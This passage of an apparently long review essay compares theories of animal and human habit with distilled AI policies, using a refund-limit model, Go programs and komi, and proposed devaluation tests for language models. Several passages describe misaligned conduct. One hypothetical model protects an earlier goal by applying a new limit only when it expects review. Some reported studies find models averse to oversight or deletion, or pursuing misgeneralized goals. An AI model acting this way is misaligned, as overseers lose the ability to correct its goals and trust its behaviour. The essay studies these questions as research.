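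Like Miller's value-free habits, the default learns from the agent's actions, not its rewards. But it copies the control policy's probabilities for every action, as Hinton's student network copied its teacher's, whereas a value-free habit copies only the action taken. Rats and the simulated agent both tended to repeat earlier choices regardless of their results, but an agent without a default did not. As further support for learning from actions, Moskovitz and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine signals in the rear of the striatum reflect how unexpected an action was, not how unexpected its reward was.

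Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, model habitual and goal-directed behaviour in one network. A simulated robot acts on a small set of internal numbers, which they call its intention. It draws these numbers from a fixed distribution when it acts by habit, and from one that depends on the goal when it pursues a goal. Such a system has no separate habit to remove, and its behaviour is habitual only when the goal does not enter the calculation.

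### Dividing control between systems

Any theory that combines a planner with a system that needs less computation must specify which one controls behaviour. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is more certain about the value of an action. The planner has the advantage early, because one new fact in its map changes every value that depends on it, whereas cached values are updated one step at a time, working back from the outcome. Once the cached values have become accurate, the cache has the advantage, because recalling a stored value adds no error, while each step of planning adds a little. Neither system becomes completely certain, because both give less weight to old experience in case the world has changed.

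In simulations by Daw and colleagues, the cache came to control lever pressing after long training, but not going to the tray, which is one step from the food and so needs little planning. Rats' visits to the tray also seem to stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, although Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive than the rest. With two levers and two foods, the simulated agent had less experience of each action, so the cache remained uncertain and the planner kept control.

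Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, take into account that planning is slow. In their model, an agent plans about an action only if

VPI > R̄ × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the action's exact value. R̄ is the average reward it has been earning per second, and τ is how many seconds planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward the agent gives up while planning.

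Perfect information has value only if it could change the agent's choice. The model therefore stores a range of likely values for each action, not a single number, and the value of perfect information (VPI) depends on how much the ranges overlap. Suppose planning takes half a second and the agent earns an average of 0.1 units of reward a second, so it forgoes 0.05 units by planning. Early in training, the ranges for pressing and resting overlap widely, VPI might be 0.2, and the agent plans. After long training, the ranges are far apart, VPI might be 0.01, and the agent presses without planning. If the food stops and the average reward falls to 0.01 units a second, the agent forgoes only 0.005 units by planning, so planning becomes worthwhile again.

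The researchers simulated 40 and 240 trials of training before devaluation. After 40 trials, the agent immediately cut back on pressing. After 240, it kept pressing at first, then began to plan again during the extinction test as its average reward fell. Dezfouli's 20 rats did the same three years later, so their recovery supports this model as much as it supports chains.

Keramati's model and Daw's both predict that a choice between two equally good foods keeps an animal goal-directed, but for different reasons. In Keramati's model, the ranges for equally good foods always overlap, so it is always worth checking which is better. If one food were much better, the ranges would separate and the choice would become habitual. In Daw's model, the difference between the foods doesn't matter, so an experiment with two unequal foods could distinguish the models.

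Keramati's model also has a weakness when someone is told about a change. The agent calculates VPI entirely from its cached values. As the researchers acknowledge, a spoken instruction can correct the planner's knowledge without affecting those values, so the agent has no reason to consult the corrected planner. A person in this state would behave like De Wit's participants on the trials when they slipped, who could pick out the worthless fruit but pressed for it anyway. This also suggests why the overseer's announcement of new priorities might fail to make a fast system deliberate, if the system judged the need for deliberation by its confidence in its old answers.

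Experiments that interfere with planning are evidence that it takes mental effort. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes one in which people played a two-step game like Gillan's while sometimes having to remember two numbers. On those trials, they showed almost no sign of using the routes and mostly repeated what had been rewarded. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex had a similar effect. If people weigh the effort of planning against its rewards, they should also plan more when more money is at stake. This game is a poor test of that prediction because, in simulations by Kool and his colleagues, agents that planned earned no more than agents that didn't.

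### Which account fits the effects of training

The theories differ in what new experience would correct an old response, as well as in what the learner stores:

| What the learner keeps | Change it can miss | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| A map and the current worth of each result | None, if its information is accurate | Nothing further |
| A cached value for each action | A new worth for the outcome, or a new result of the action | Repeating the action and getting the new result |
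| Predictions of later situations | A new route | Experiencing the new route from its start |
| The strength of each response | Any change in results | Doing something else instead |
| The value of a whole chain | A new worth for an outcome inside it | Completing the chain with poor results, or choosing step by step again |
| A default that leaves out the goal | A new goal | Overriding it until it copies the new behaviour |

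The models of Daw and Keramati reproduce Adams's main result, that rats stop responding to devaluation after long training with one lever and one food. They also explain why rats with a choice of two foods remain sensitive. They do not fit as well with the alcohol experiment by Smeets and her colleagues, in which rats with one lever and one reward remained sensitive after 100 sessions. Both models predict that so simple a task would be habitual by then, and Keramati's simulated agent had stopped planning after about 100 trials. Gillan's results are also hard to explain with cached values, because the people most inclined to repeat a rewarded choice were no worse at stopping when the reward became worthless.

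The theory of value-free habits fits this evidence somewhat better, provided that something besides repetition affects control, as Adams's rats with extra sessions of free food suggest. Miller and colleagues therefore include a rule that gives the planner more influence when reward depends closely on action, and their simulations then reproduce the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. The rule would also explain the alcohol experiment, which used a ratio schedule. The strength rule explains the effect of choice as well, because a rat that divides its presses equally between two levers develops a strength of about 0.5 for each, so habit favours neither.

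The experiments on people are harder to use. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found, as De Wit's team had, that more repetition did not make people respond more habitually, although they reported that their responses felt more automatic. One explanation it offers is that habits take weeks or months to form. The strength rule also allows the opposite explanation, that the responses were already near their maximum strength. With α at 0.1, a response reaches 92% of its maximum after 24 repetitions, so 240 could add very little. Until somebody measures α independently, the missing effect of practice gives the rule little support, because the rule can explain it by either too little training or too much.

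Hardwick's participants made errors when they had to hurry but followed the new rule when they had more time. This fits better with theories in which the old response remains available alongside the planner than with theories in which control transfers completely. In Moskovitz's model, the control policy can also override a strong default, but it does so at every step. To explain the hurried errors, the model would need the additional assumption that the default's answer is ready sooner.

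None of these rules explains why Adams's rats stayed sensitive after about 500 presses over two days but not after about 500 presses over ten days. They update after each action or reward and have no term for the days between sessions.

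## When a distilled policy can respond to changed values, and when it cannot

In the theories of habit above, a learner does not respond to a change in something it has not stored. A distilled model can fail in the same way, and its designers can often predict the failure because they choose its inputs and training examples.

A slow overseer gives the answer a(s, v) in situation s when her values are v. During training her values are v₀, so distillation fits a policy to a(s, v₀). If her values later change to v₁, even a policy that fits these answers perfectly is right only where a(s, v₁) equals a(s, v₀). Where they differ, its answers are out of date unless something makes them change too.

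### A refund limit

Suppose an online shop approves refund claims under £100 and refuses the rest. A manager has applied this rule to thousands of claims, and engineers have distilled her verdicts into a small model that immediately approves or refuses a claim based on its amount. Claims are spread evenly between zero and £200. After a bad year, the manager lowers the limit to £50.

The model still approves every claim under £100. It is wrong about those between £50 and £100, a quarter of all claims, and right about the rest.

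Whether anyone notices the problem depends on how they check. An auditor who checks 20 claims at random has only about a 0.3% chance of missing it. An auditor who checks only claims above £100, because those would cost the shop most if the model wrongly approved them, will never find an error. Customer complaints won't expose the problem either, because customers complain about refusals, and every refusal is correct under the new limit. Half of the approvals are wrong, and the shop pays out about £2,500 per hundred claims instead of the £625 the manager intends.

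Random checks work well here because many claims fall in the affected band. If only 2% of claims fell between £50 and £100, an auditor who checked 50 random claims would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

### What the training examples have to contain

The engineers could have trained the model in several ways, which differ in whether training gives it any reason to follow a new limit.

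| What the model reads | Limit during training | Does training favour a model that would follow a new limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Always £100 | No, and no model of this kind could follow one |
| The claim and the current limit | Always £100 | No, although the model could follow one |
| The claim and the current limit | Varies | Yes, at least within the range it has met |
| The claim, which contains clues to the limit | Varies along with the clues | Only if the clues change too |

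A model that reads only the claim makes the same decision on a £75 claim whatever limit the manager now wants, because the new limit is not in its input.

The engineers might instead include the limit in the model's input, so that someone can edit it later. If every training example has a limit of £100, a model that uses the limit and a model that ignores it give the same verdicts on every example, so training the model to match the manager's verdicts cannot favour either. The model's response to an edited limit then depends on details of its design and training that nobody chose for that purpose.

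A very simple model shows how arbitrary the result can be. It gives each claim a score, wx + uL + b, where x is the amount and L is the limit, and approves the claim if the score is above zero. Training starts with w, u and b at zero and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the errors. Because L never varies, u and b do the same job, and whenever training changes b, it changes u by L times as much. Once the model has learned to approve claims under £100, changing the limit from L₀ to L₁ moves its cut-off to

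£100 × (L₀L₁ + 1) / (L₀² + 1)

Suppose three teams build this model but enter the limit in different ways. The three models behave identically at the old limit of £100, but respond differently when it falls to £50. The first team enters the limit in pounds, so L goes from 100 to 50 and the cut-off moves to almost exactly £50. The second enters it in hundreds of pounds, so L goes from 1 to 0.5 and the cut-off moves to £75. The third enters the difference from the usual limit. That difference was zero throughout training, so u never changed and the cut-off stays at £100.

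This way of training is misleading because the design lists the limit as an input and every test at £100 succeeds. A manager who changes the limit has good reason to think the new limit will apply, so she does not ask for retraining. If the model's only input were the claim, she would at least know that it needed retraining.

A language model may follow the edited limit anyway, because it usually learned to follow many different instructions before distillation. Engineers rely on this earlier training when they give a model a written policy to read at the time of use. But distillation with a constant limit does not train the model further to respond to changes in that limit.

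Suppose the training examples have different limits, each with the verdict the manager would give under that limit. A model that ignores the limit then makes errors, and training corrects them. How strongly it does so depends on how much the limit varies. If the limit is £100 in 99% of examples and £50 in the rest, a model that ignores it is wrong about only one example in 400. Examples with limits between £80 and £120 also give no direct evidence about what to do at £50. The manager has to give verdicts under limits she does not hold, too. That is easy for refunds, but the overseer who compares transit designs would have to judge them as if she cared about different things, and she might not do it well.

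Sometimes a model can infer the overseer's values without reading them. Suppose the shop's Leeds branch has a limit of £100, its London branch has a limit of £50, and each claim names the branch. The model learns to approve a £75 claim in Leeds and refuse it in London. If Leeds then lowers its limit to £50, claims from Leeds look the same as before, so the model keeps approving £75 claims there, even though it has learned to apply a £50 limit to claims from London.

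### Go programs and a change of komi

Computer Go provides real systems trained in several of these ways. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to control more territory. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. If Black finishes exactly seven points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. Changing the komi therefore keeps the moves and their effects the same but changes what some final positions are worth, much as illness changes what a pellet is worth to a rat.

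DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, distils a slow search into a fast network. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. The improved network then guides the next search. The program reached a rating of 5,185 with search, and the network alone reached 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

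The network's input shows the current board position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. Silver and colleagues include whose turn it is because "the komi is not observable". White always gets the bonus, so the network can learn its effect from the colour of the player and store it in the weights. The researchers played their matches at a komi of 7.5, and *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero and related programs also trained only at 7.5. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore like the refund model that reads only the claim.

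If the komi dropped to 6.5, this network would suggest the same moves and give the same estimates as before. The search could do a little better, because it scores finished simulated games by the rules, which programmers could update with the new komi. For unfinished games, it relies on the network's estimates, which assume a komi of 7.5, so in the middle of a game the search would be almost as out of date as the network alone. An overseer who changes her priorities but still relies on the old model for help could have the same problem.

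Researchers disagree about how much this matters in play. Morandin and colleagues write that such programs cannot be used at a komi of 6.5. That seems too strong, because Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, report that people often used networks trained at 7.5 for games at 6.5 and that the difference rarely changed the result. One exception was a game that DeepZenGo lost to the top player Mi Yuting at the World Go Championship.

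These programs may get into such close games more often than by chance. As Morandin and colleagues observe, the programs maximise the probability of winning, not the margin, so they choose weaker moves when ahead and often win by very little. A program that plays White and finishes seven points behind on the board wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 and loses by half a point with a komi of 6.5.

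One of DeepZenGo's developers suggested a workaround. The program also judged positions by playing quick simulated games to the end, and he proposed scoring these with a komi of 5.5. Combining the results with the network's estimate for 7.5 should approximate an estimate for 6.5. An example from Wu and colleagues suggests that this correction is only rough. In one position, their own network estimated Black's chance of winning at 42.4% for a komi of either 5.5 or 6.5, and at 34.0% for 7.5. Averaging the estimates for 5.5 and 7.5 would give about 38%, which is too low for 6.5.

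Wu and colleagues instead gave their network 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. A single finished game provides a training label for all of them. If Black finishes seven points ahead, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below seven and a loss at every komi above it. A user who changes the komi only has to read a different output.

Morandin and colleagues object that scoring a finished game in this way assumes that players fight for every point. A player who is sure to win with a komi of 7.5 has no reason to seek three more points, so the final score does not show what she would have achieved with another komi. Engineers who relabel an overseer's old decisions to fit her new values would face a similar problem, because with those values she might have asked different questions along the way.

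Morandin and colleagues therefore varied the komi during play. Their network estimates α, the lead on the board that the player to move can expect, and β, which is higher when the result is more certain. The player's chance of winning is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k)))

where k is the komi, counted as positive for White and negative for Black. If Black expects to lead by seven points and β is 1, Black's chance is about 62% at a komi of 6.5 and 38% at 7.5. The komi enters after the network has predicted the lead, much as a successor representation stores its predictions separately from what each situation is worth.

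Once the players are good, only a few komi values near the fair one make for a meaningful game from an empty board. To keep the komi varied, the researchers therefore started new games from positions in which one side was well ahead, with a komi that made the chances even again. They tested this only on a 7×7 board, while standard Go uses 19×19. They also left the komi out of the network's input in their first experiments, so its move suggestions could not depend on the komi directly.

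KataGo comes closest to the refund model trained on many limits. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) gave its network the komi as an input, along with the rules on repeated positions and on whether players may capture their own stones, and varied all of these during self-play. In 95% of games, he drew the komi from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1, cut off three points either side. In the other 5%, he used a standard deviation of 10 to include very unusual values.

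The komi varied across KataGo's training games, so a network that ignored it would have made worse predictions, and training therefore favoured responding to it. A user can now set the komi to 6.5 without retraining the network. Wu thinks the variation very likely had little effect on how strong the program became or how fast it learned. However, he played his matches against rival programs at 7.5, so their results do not measure how well KataGo plays at other values.

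### Policies that leave out the goal on purpose

Some researchers hide the goal from a distilled policy. They want an agent to learn what its tasks have in common, such as how to walk, which hardly depends on where it is going.

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, trained a separate policy for each task and distilled all of them into one shared policy. Training rewards each task policy for success at its own task but penalises it for departing from the shared policy. The shared policy ends up close to the average of the *n* task policies:

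π₀(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s)

If half the tasks call for a left turn at a given point and half call for a right turn, the shared policy turns each way half the time.

In one experiment, a corridor joined two rooms, and the goal was in a different place in each task. The shared policy received the agent's position, last move and last reward, but not the location of the goal. In the corridor, it learned to keep going in the same direction. This makes sense because an agent in the corridor is usually heading for the room that contains its goal, so its last move is a clue to where the goal is. If somebody moved the goal to the room behind the agent, the shared policy would still tend to keep moving away from it.

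Agents trained with the shared policy learned faster here than agents that learned each task separately. In three-dimensional computer games, they also did better on mazes and navigation. On eight laser-tag tasks, which differed more from each other, they did not do significantly better than agents trained separately.

*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) divides the agent's observations into a part that the shared policy, called the default policy, receives and a part that it does not. The paper shows that the best default policy is the agent's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the default policy. Suppose the refund model trained on claims from both branches, three quarters of them from Leeds, but was not given the branch. It would then do best to approve a £75 claim with probability 75%, which neither branch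 wants.

Such a policy is useful because an agent often gets no reward until it reaches its target, and random movements seldom take it there. A default policy that has learned to walk keeps the agent moving while it looks for the target. Galashov and colleagues found that such a policy greatly sped up learning for simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies when rewards were rare. In most tasks, the gains were largest when it received only the state of the body, such as the joint angles. The default policy had little or no effect when bodies were simple or rewards were frequent.

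The researchers also measured how far a four-legged agent departed from its default as it moved from target to target. It stayed close to the default between targets and departed from it near each one, where it had to stop and turn. A default with access to all the information might have copied the agent, turns included, which would have made it less useful in other tasks. The restricted default also sped up learning when the researchers transferred it to a new task.

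In another set of games, the agent had 648 possible actions, and one version of the default policy received no input. This version learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. Agents trained with it did better than agents whose default chose evenly among all the actions, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used a smaller, hand-picked set of actions.

Hiding the goal from the default policy does little harm in these systems, because another policy that can respond to the goal chooses the agent's actions. The default alone could not respond to a new goal, which is why Moskovitz and colleagues could use a default policy as a theory of habit. If someone kept only the default to save computation, the agent would walk well but would not go where its user now wants.

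### Insensitivity without practice

Unlike Adams's overtrained rats, the refund model does not need long practice to become insensitive to a changed limit. If its only input is the claim, it cannot follow a new limit however many examples it trains on, and more training at the old limit only makes it apply that limit more accurately. In the simple scoring model, too, once the old rule had been learned, the new cut-off depended on the units in which the engineers wrote the limit, not on the length of training.

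The closest parallel is Perez and Dickinson's rat that settles into a steady rhythm, because a lack of variation is the cause there too. But their rat varied its pressing at first and had already learned what the lever did. The manager's limit never varied in the model's training examples, so the model may never have learned what the limit did.

Coutureau and Killcross's overtrained rats still knew what the lever brought, so that knowledge could be recovered. The refund model reads only the claim, so it has no such knowledge to recover. It is more like a rat that has not yet found out that the food is spoiled.

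A model that reads the limit but was trained only at £100 is closer to having a habit, because it may read a new limit and still make the same decisions. The amount of training it has had won't show whether it will respond to a new limit. To find out, someone has to change the limit to £50 and give it a claim for £75.

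## How to test an AI system for habit

If a model approves a £75 refund claim after someone lowers the limit to £50, its answer is out of date, but that does not prove the model has a habit. Some rats kept pressing a lever because they had not yet tasted the food in its new state, and some people kept pressing a key because they still liked the snack. A model can also give an old answer for reasons unrelated to practice.

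### Other reasons for an old answer

The model may not know that the change applies to this claim. Perhaps the manager announced it in an email that never entered the model's context, or the model thought it covered only purchases made from next month. The tester can check by asking the model what limit applies to the claim. If it answers £50 and still approves the claim, ignorance does not explain the approval. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes newer models that correctly identify a new goal and drift from it anyway.

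A subtler misreading can look like the effect of overtraining. Garrett et al. (2023) analysed a theoretical learner that has no habits and always plans, but has to infer which of several situations it is in. After overtraining, it became insensitive to devaluation, possibly because it inferred that the spoiled food belonged to a different situation from the lever. An AI model might likewise treat a new limit as irrelevant if the announcement looks nothing like its training examples. The tester can state the new limit in the form and place where the model usually reads it, which should correct a misreading but not a habit.

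Another possibility is that the model never acted for that outcome. A shop might train its model to approve refund claims promptly because quick refunds earn good reviews, and later tell it that reviews no longer matter. If the model carries on as before, reviews may never have influenced it. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argue in *Kicking the habit* that a devaluation test is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets outcomes that might control the behaviour. The tester should therefore check whether changing the outcome affects a model with little training. If it doesn't, the same failure after long training isn't evidence that practice made the behaviour a habit.

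A means may also have become an end. The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that a motive can outlive the purpose it first served, as when a miser goes on hoarding money he will never spend. Similarly, an assistant that handles refunds might learn to keep refund payments low while the shop is short of cash, and go on doing so when the shop has plenty. Its behaviour would still be goal-directed, but the goal would now be low payments. To test for this, the tester can remove the option to refuse claims. A model that pursues low payments should find another way to achieve them, such as offering vouchers or asking for more evidence, while a model that refuses out of habit would not.

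A system can persist with a goal without long practice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people and models in a fishing game where switching goals is sometimes the better choice. GPT-5 stuck with its current goal more than people did. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, seemed to share some human biases, but the researchers attribute this to its generally poor play.

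The most worrying possibility is that the model deliberately protects an earlier goal. An assistant trained to put customers first might understand the new limit, judge it unfair, and approve the £75 claim anyway. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites earlier studies as evidence that models can behave in goal-directed or misaligned ways under some conditions of training and use. A model protecting a goal should answer according to the consequences it expects, so it might apply the new limit only when it believes a manager will review the claim. A habit should produce the same answer either way. More time to think should also weaken a habit, as it did for Hardwick's participants, but there is no reason to expect it to weaken a deliberate choice.

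Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) object to the view that goals drive all behaviour because its defenders can always propose another hidden goal. If a professor keeps walking to an old entrance, someone can say that he had a leftover goal of using it, and ruling out a hundred such goals would not rule out the next. This objection is much weaker if whoever proposes a hidden goal has to name it before the test and say what it predicts.

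### Whether outcomes affect the model

De Houwer's condition is a serious obstacle with language models, because it is unclear how far any particular outcome controls what they do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal they have been given:

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

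In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some error. If random choices gave towers of 15 centimetres on average, the model's abilities allowed 17, and it managed 16.5, it would score 0.75.

The researchers tested each part of the job separately to estimate how well each model's abilities would let it do the whole job. This matters because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from early 2025 or before. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements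 when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the prompt urged it to "really go for it", and worse ones when it was told that its answer didn't matter. The second prompt is a crude form of devaluation. A high score alone does not rule out habit, because an overtrained rat that still wants its food would perform well too. Everitt and his co-authors note a similar problem with counting how many measurements a model takes before it stops. Some models get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

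Zhou and Ackerman asked whether the outcomes a model chooses in a questionnaire affect how well it works. They had seven models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus) choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as rescuing different animals or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of them predicted, on average, 94% of the others.

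The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three judges, also language models, compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and did not reliably win in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. An instruction to make a real effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

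If researchers used one of these outcomes in a devaluation experiment, the model would probably work just as well after the outcome had lost its value. It would look habitual, although it had never worked for that outcome. The models did produce worse work when success would fund something harmful, so outcomes described in a prompt can affect performance. The outcomes were only promised, and models may treat outcomes they have earned during training differently. The researchers did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

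### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an experiment that starts with outcomes earned in training. They want to know when an experiment on an AI system can provide evidence about a human psychiatric condition, and their example is compulsive behaviour. The theories to compare are the two from the research on OCD, weak goal-directed control and excess habit. The procedure has five parts:

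1. Researchers make identical copies of an agent and reward them for particular responses to particular cues. They train one copy briefly and another at length.
2. They devalue an outcome, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent that it is now worthless.
3. They test both copies without feedback, as in an extinction test.
4. They check whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome.
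5. They silence the pathway inside the agent that links the cue directly to the response, and see whether the agent now responds to the devaluation.

The two theories predict different results:

| Test of an agent that persists | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Similar persistence after both | Persistence only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
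| Silencing the pathway | Persistence continues | Sensitivity returns |

A refund model that ignores the limit because it was always £100 in training would fit the middle column better, since its insensitivity does not depend on long practice.

Silencing the habitual part of a network is the machine equivalent of inactivating the infralimbic cortex in Coutureau and Killcross's rats. Schulz and Scheuber consider it the most informative test, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about habits and might imitate the textbook pattern. Silencing changes the network but not the text it is given, so imitation cannot explain a difference between the results before and after. Researchers can use this test only if they can separate the habitual part from the goal-directed part. This is possible in Moskovitz's agent, which has a separate default network, but the parts of language models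 rarely separate so cleanly. The design also leaves out Miller's value-free habits, because that theory makes the same predictions here as excess habit.

Researchers can already train language models on the consequences of their own actions. Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports one such experiment, using pairs of identical copies of a small model. The two copies in each pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. This is evidence that the link between action and reward has a lasting effect on the model, but not that the model remembers which action earned which reward.

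### The told copy

To test whether a trained model is acting out what it has read, Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing it with a told copy. This is the same model before the training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. For the refund model, the told copy would read that it had approved thousands of claims under £100, then be given the new limit and judge the £75 claim.

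If the told copy also approves the claim, reading about the history was enough to produce the old answer, so the researchers cannot attribute the trained copy's approval to practice. If the told copy refuses and the trained copy approves, training had an effect that the description did not. The second conclusion holds only if the told copy has first shown on a separate task that it can use such a description, because a small model may be unable to use any.

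Even then, a difference between the copies does not fully rule out an influence from text the model read earlier, because the same information may have different effects in the context and in the weights. Reward may also have strengthened a character the model learned from that text, such as a stubborn clerk. Researchers would have to test this separately, for instance by telling another copy to play the clerk.

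### What would count as a positive result

Suppose the manager lowers the limit from £100 to £50 and the tester submits 100 claims between those amounts. The briefly trained copy wrongly approves 5, the copy with long training approves 60, and the told copy approves about 5. Every copy gives the new limit correctly when asked, approves nearly all claims under £50 and refuses nearly all above £100, so the long training has not simply damaged the model. The results are the same whether or not the model expects a review. These results would be good evidence that practice had made the model insensitive to the change. If silencing a pathway then cut the 60 wrong approvals to 5, the tester would also know that the model had kept the ability to use the new limit.

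If the briefly trained copy also approved 60, practice would be a poor explanation. The devaluation might have failed, as *Habits Need Time* argues it probably did in experiments on people with little training. The tester would have to check whether the model had understood the change and whether its answers had ever depended on the limit.

### What researchers have tested so far

Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or produced a comparable state in one. Of these, 25 dealt with emotion and psychopathology in language models, 11 were AI safety studies, and 7 concerned agents that learn by trial and error. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that had not had the same experience. But none of the studies of machines trained on text ruled out that the machine was reproducing what it had read, and none used a copy that was told about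 the experience without having it.

Only three studies tested a named theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. One was about the disorganised speech of psychosis, one was about depression, and the third, Schulz's study of action and reward, compared theories of learned helplessness. Two language models classified the 43 studies and agreed on the type of state in 41 of them, but no person checked their work. The search probably also missed machine-learning studies that do not use psychiatric terms.

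A search found no outcome-devaluation experiment on a language model, and Schulz and Scheuber write that nobody has run their design. Moskovitz and colleagues varied the length of training in their simulated agent from 100 to 2,000 trials, but after pressing the lever stopped bringing a reward, they gave the agent another 750 trials with feedback to adjust.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports the closest experiment on language models. Models played a game in which they weighed points against consequences such as losing computing hardware, coming under closer oversight or being deleted. A model might avoid these consequences because they would hurt its score in later rounds, so the researchers removed those rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became less averse to losing hardware, as expected, but more sensitive to oversight. The researchers suggest that training may have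 given the models aversions that do not adjust to how much of the game is left. But they did not compare copies with different amounts of training, so they cannot tell whether practice produced these aversions or whether the models had ever avoided oversight for the sake of the game.

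## Evidence that trained models fall back on practised behaviour

Without a devaluation experiment on a language model, the nearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers changed something so that a system's usual behaviour became wrong. The systems included game-playing agents, small networks trained on artificial data, and commercial language models. The old behaviour often persisted, but most of the studies cannot show that practice was the cause because they did not compare systems with more and less practice.

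### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skill.

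*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent that runs to the right will reach many coins by accident, so the score is weak evidence that the trained agent was pursuing the coin.

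This behaviour need not be a habit. On every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand wall, so training could not favour an agent that pursued the coin over one that headed for the wall. The training of the refund model had the same problem, because the limit it read was always £100. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and then varied the coin's position during training. Spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. These experiments varied the coin's position, so they give no reason to attribute the agent's behaviour to the amount of practice.

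### How a settled route creates a false cue

In the coin game, the designers built the misleading cue into the levels. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can create such a cue by its own behaviour.

In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for the right goal, and loses 1 for the wrong goal and 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees where it is, but it sees the signal only once, so at first it has to remember the colour. With practice it settles on two routes, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one. From then on, its position reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

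The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes agents slide from the upper route to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still find its goal, but one that saw green and relies on its position follows the lower route to the purple goal.

Suau and his co-authors call this policy confounding, because the agent's policy produces a link between position and reward that does not hold in general. They define it as

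R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Here Φ(s) is the part of the situation the agent takes into account, in this case its position. R^π is the reward it can expect for action *a* while it follows policy π. The term "do" means somebody puts the agent in that position, however it would normally have got there. An agent that reaches the green goal by its own route always earns 1 point, because it goes there only after a green signal. If somebody put it beside the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be 1 or −1.

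The effect depended on how long the agents trained. Some were trained with PPO, a method that learns only from what the current policy does. Averaged over ten runs, their performance on the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they had settled on their routes, although they still did well on the ordinary maze. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of past experience, kept doing well on both mazes when the store held 100,000 experiences. When it held only the latest 10,000, their performance declined too, because the store soon contained little except the settled routes.

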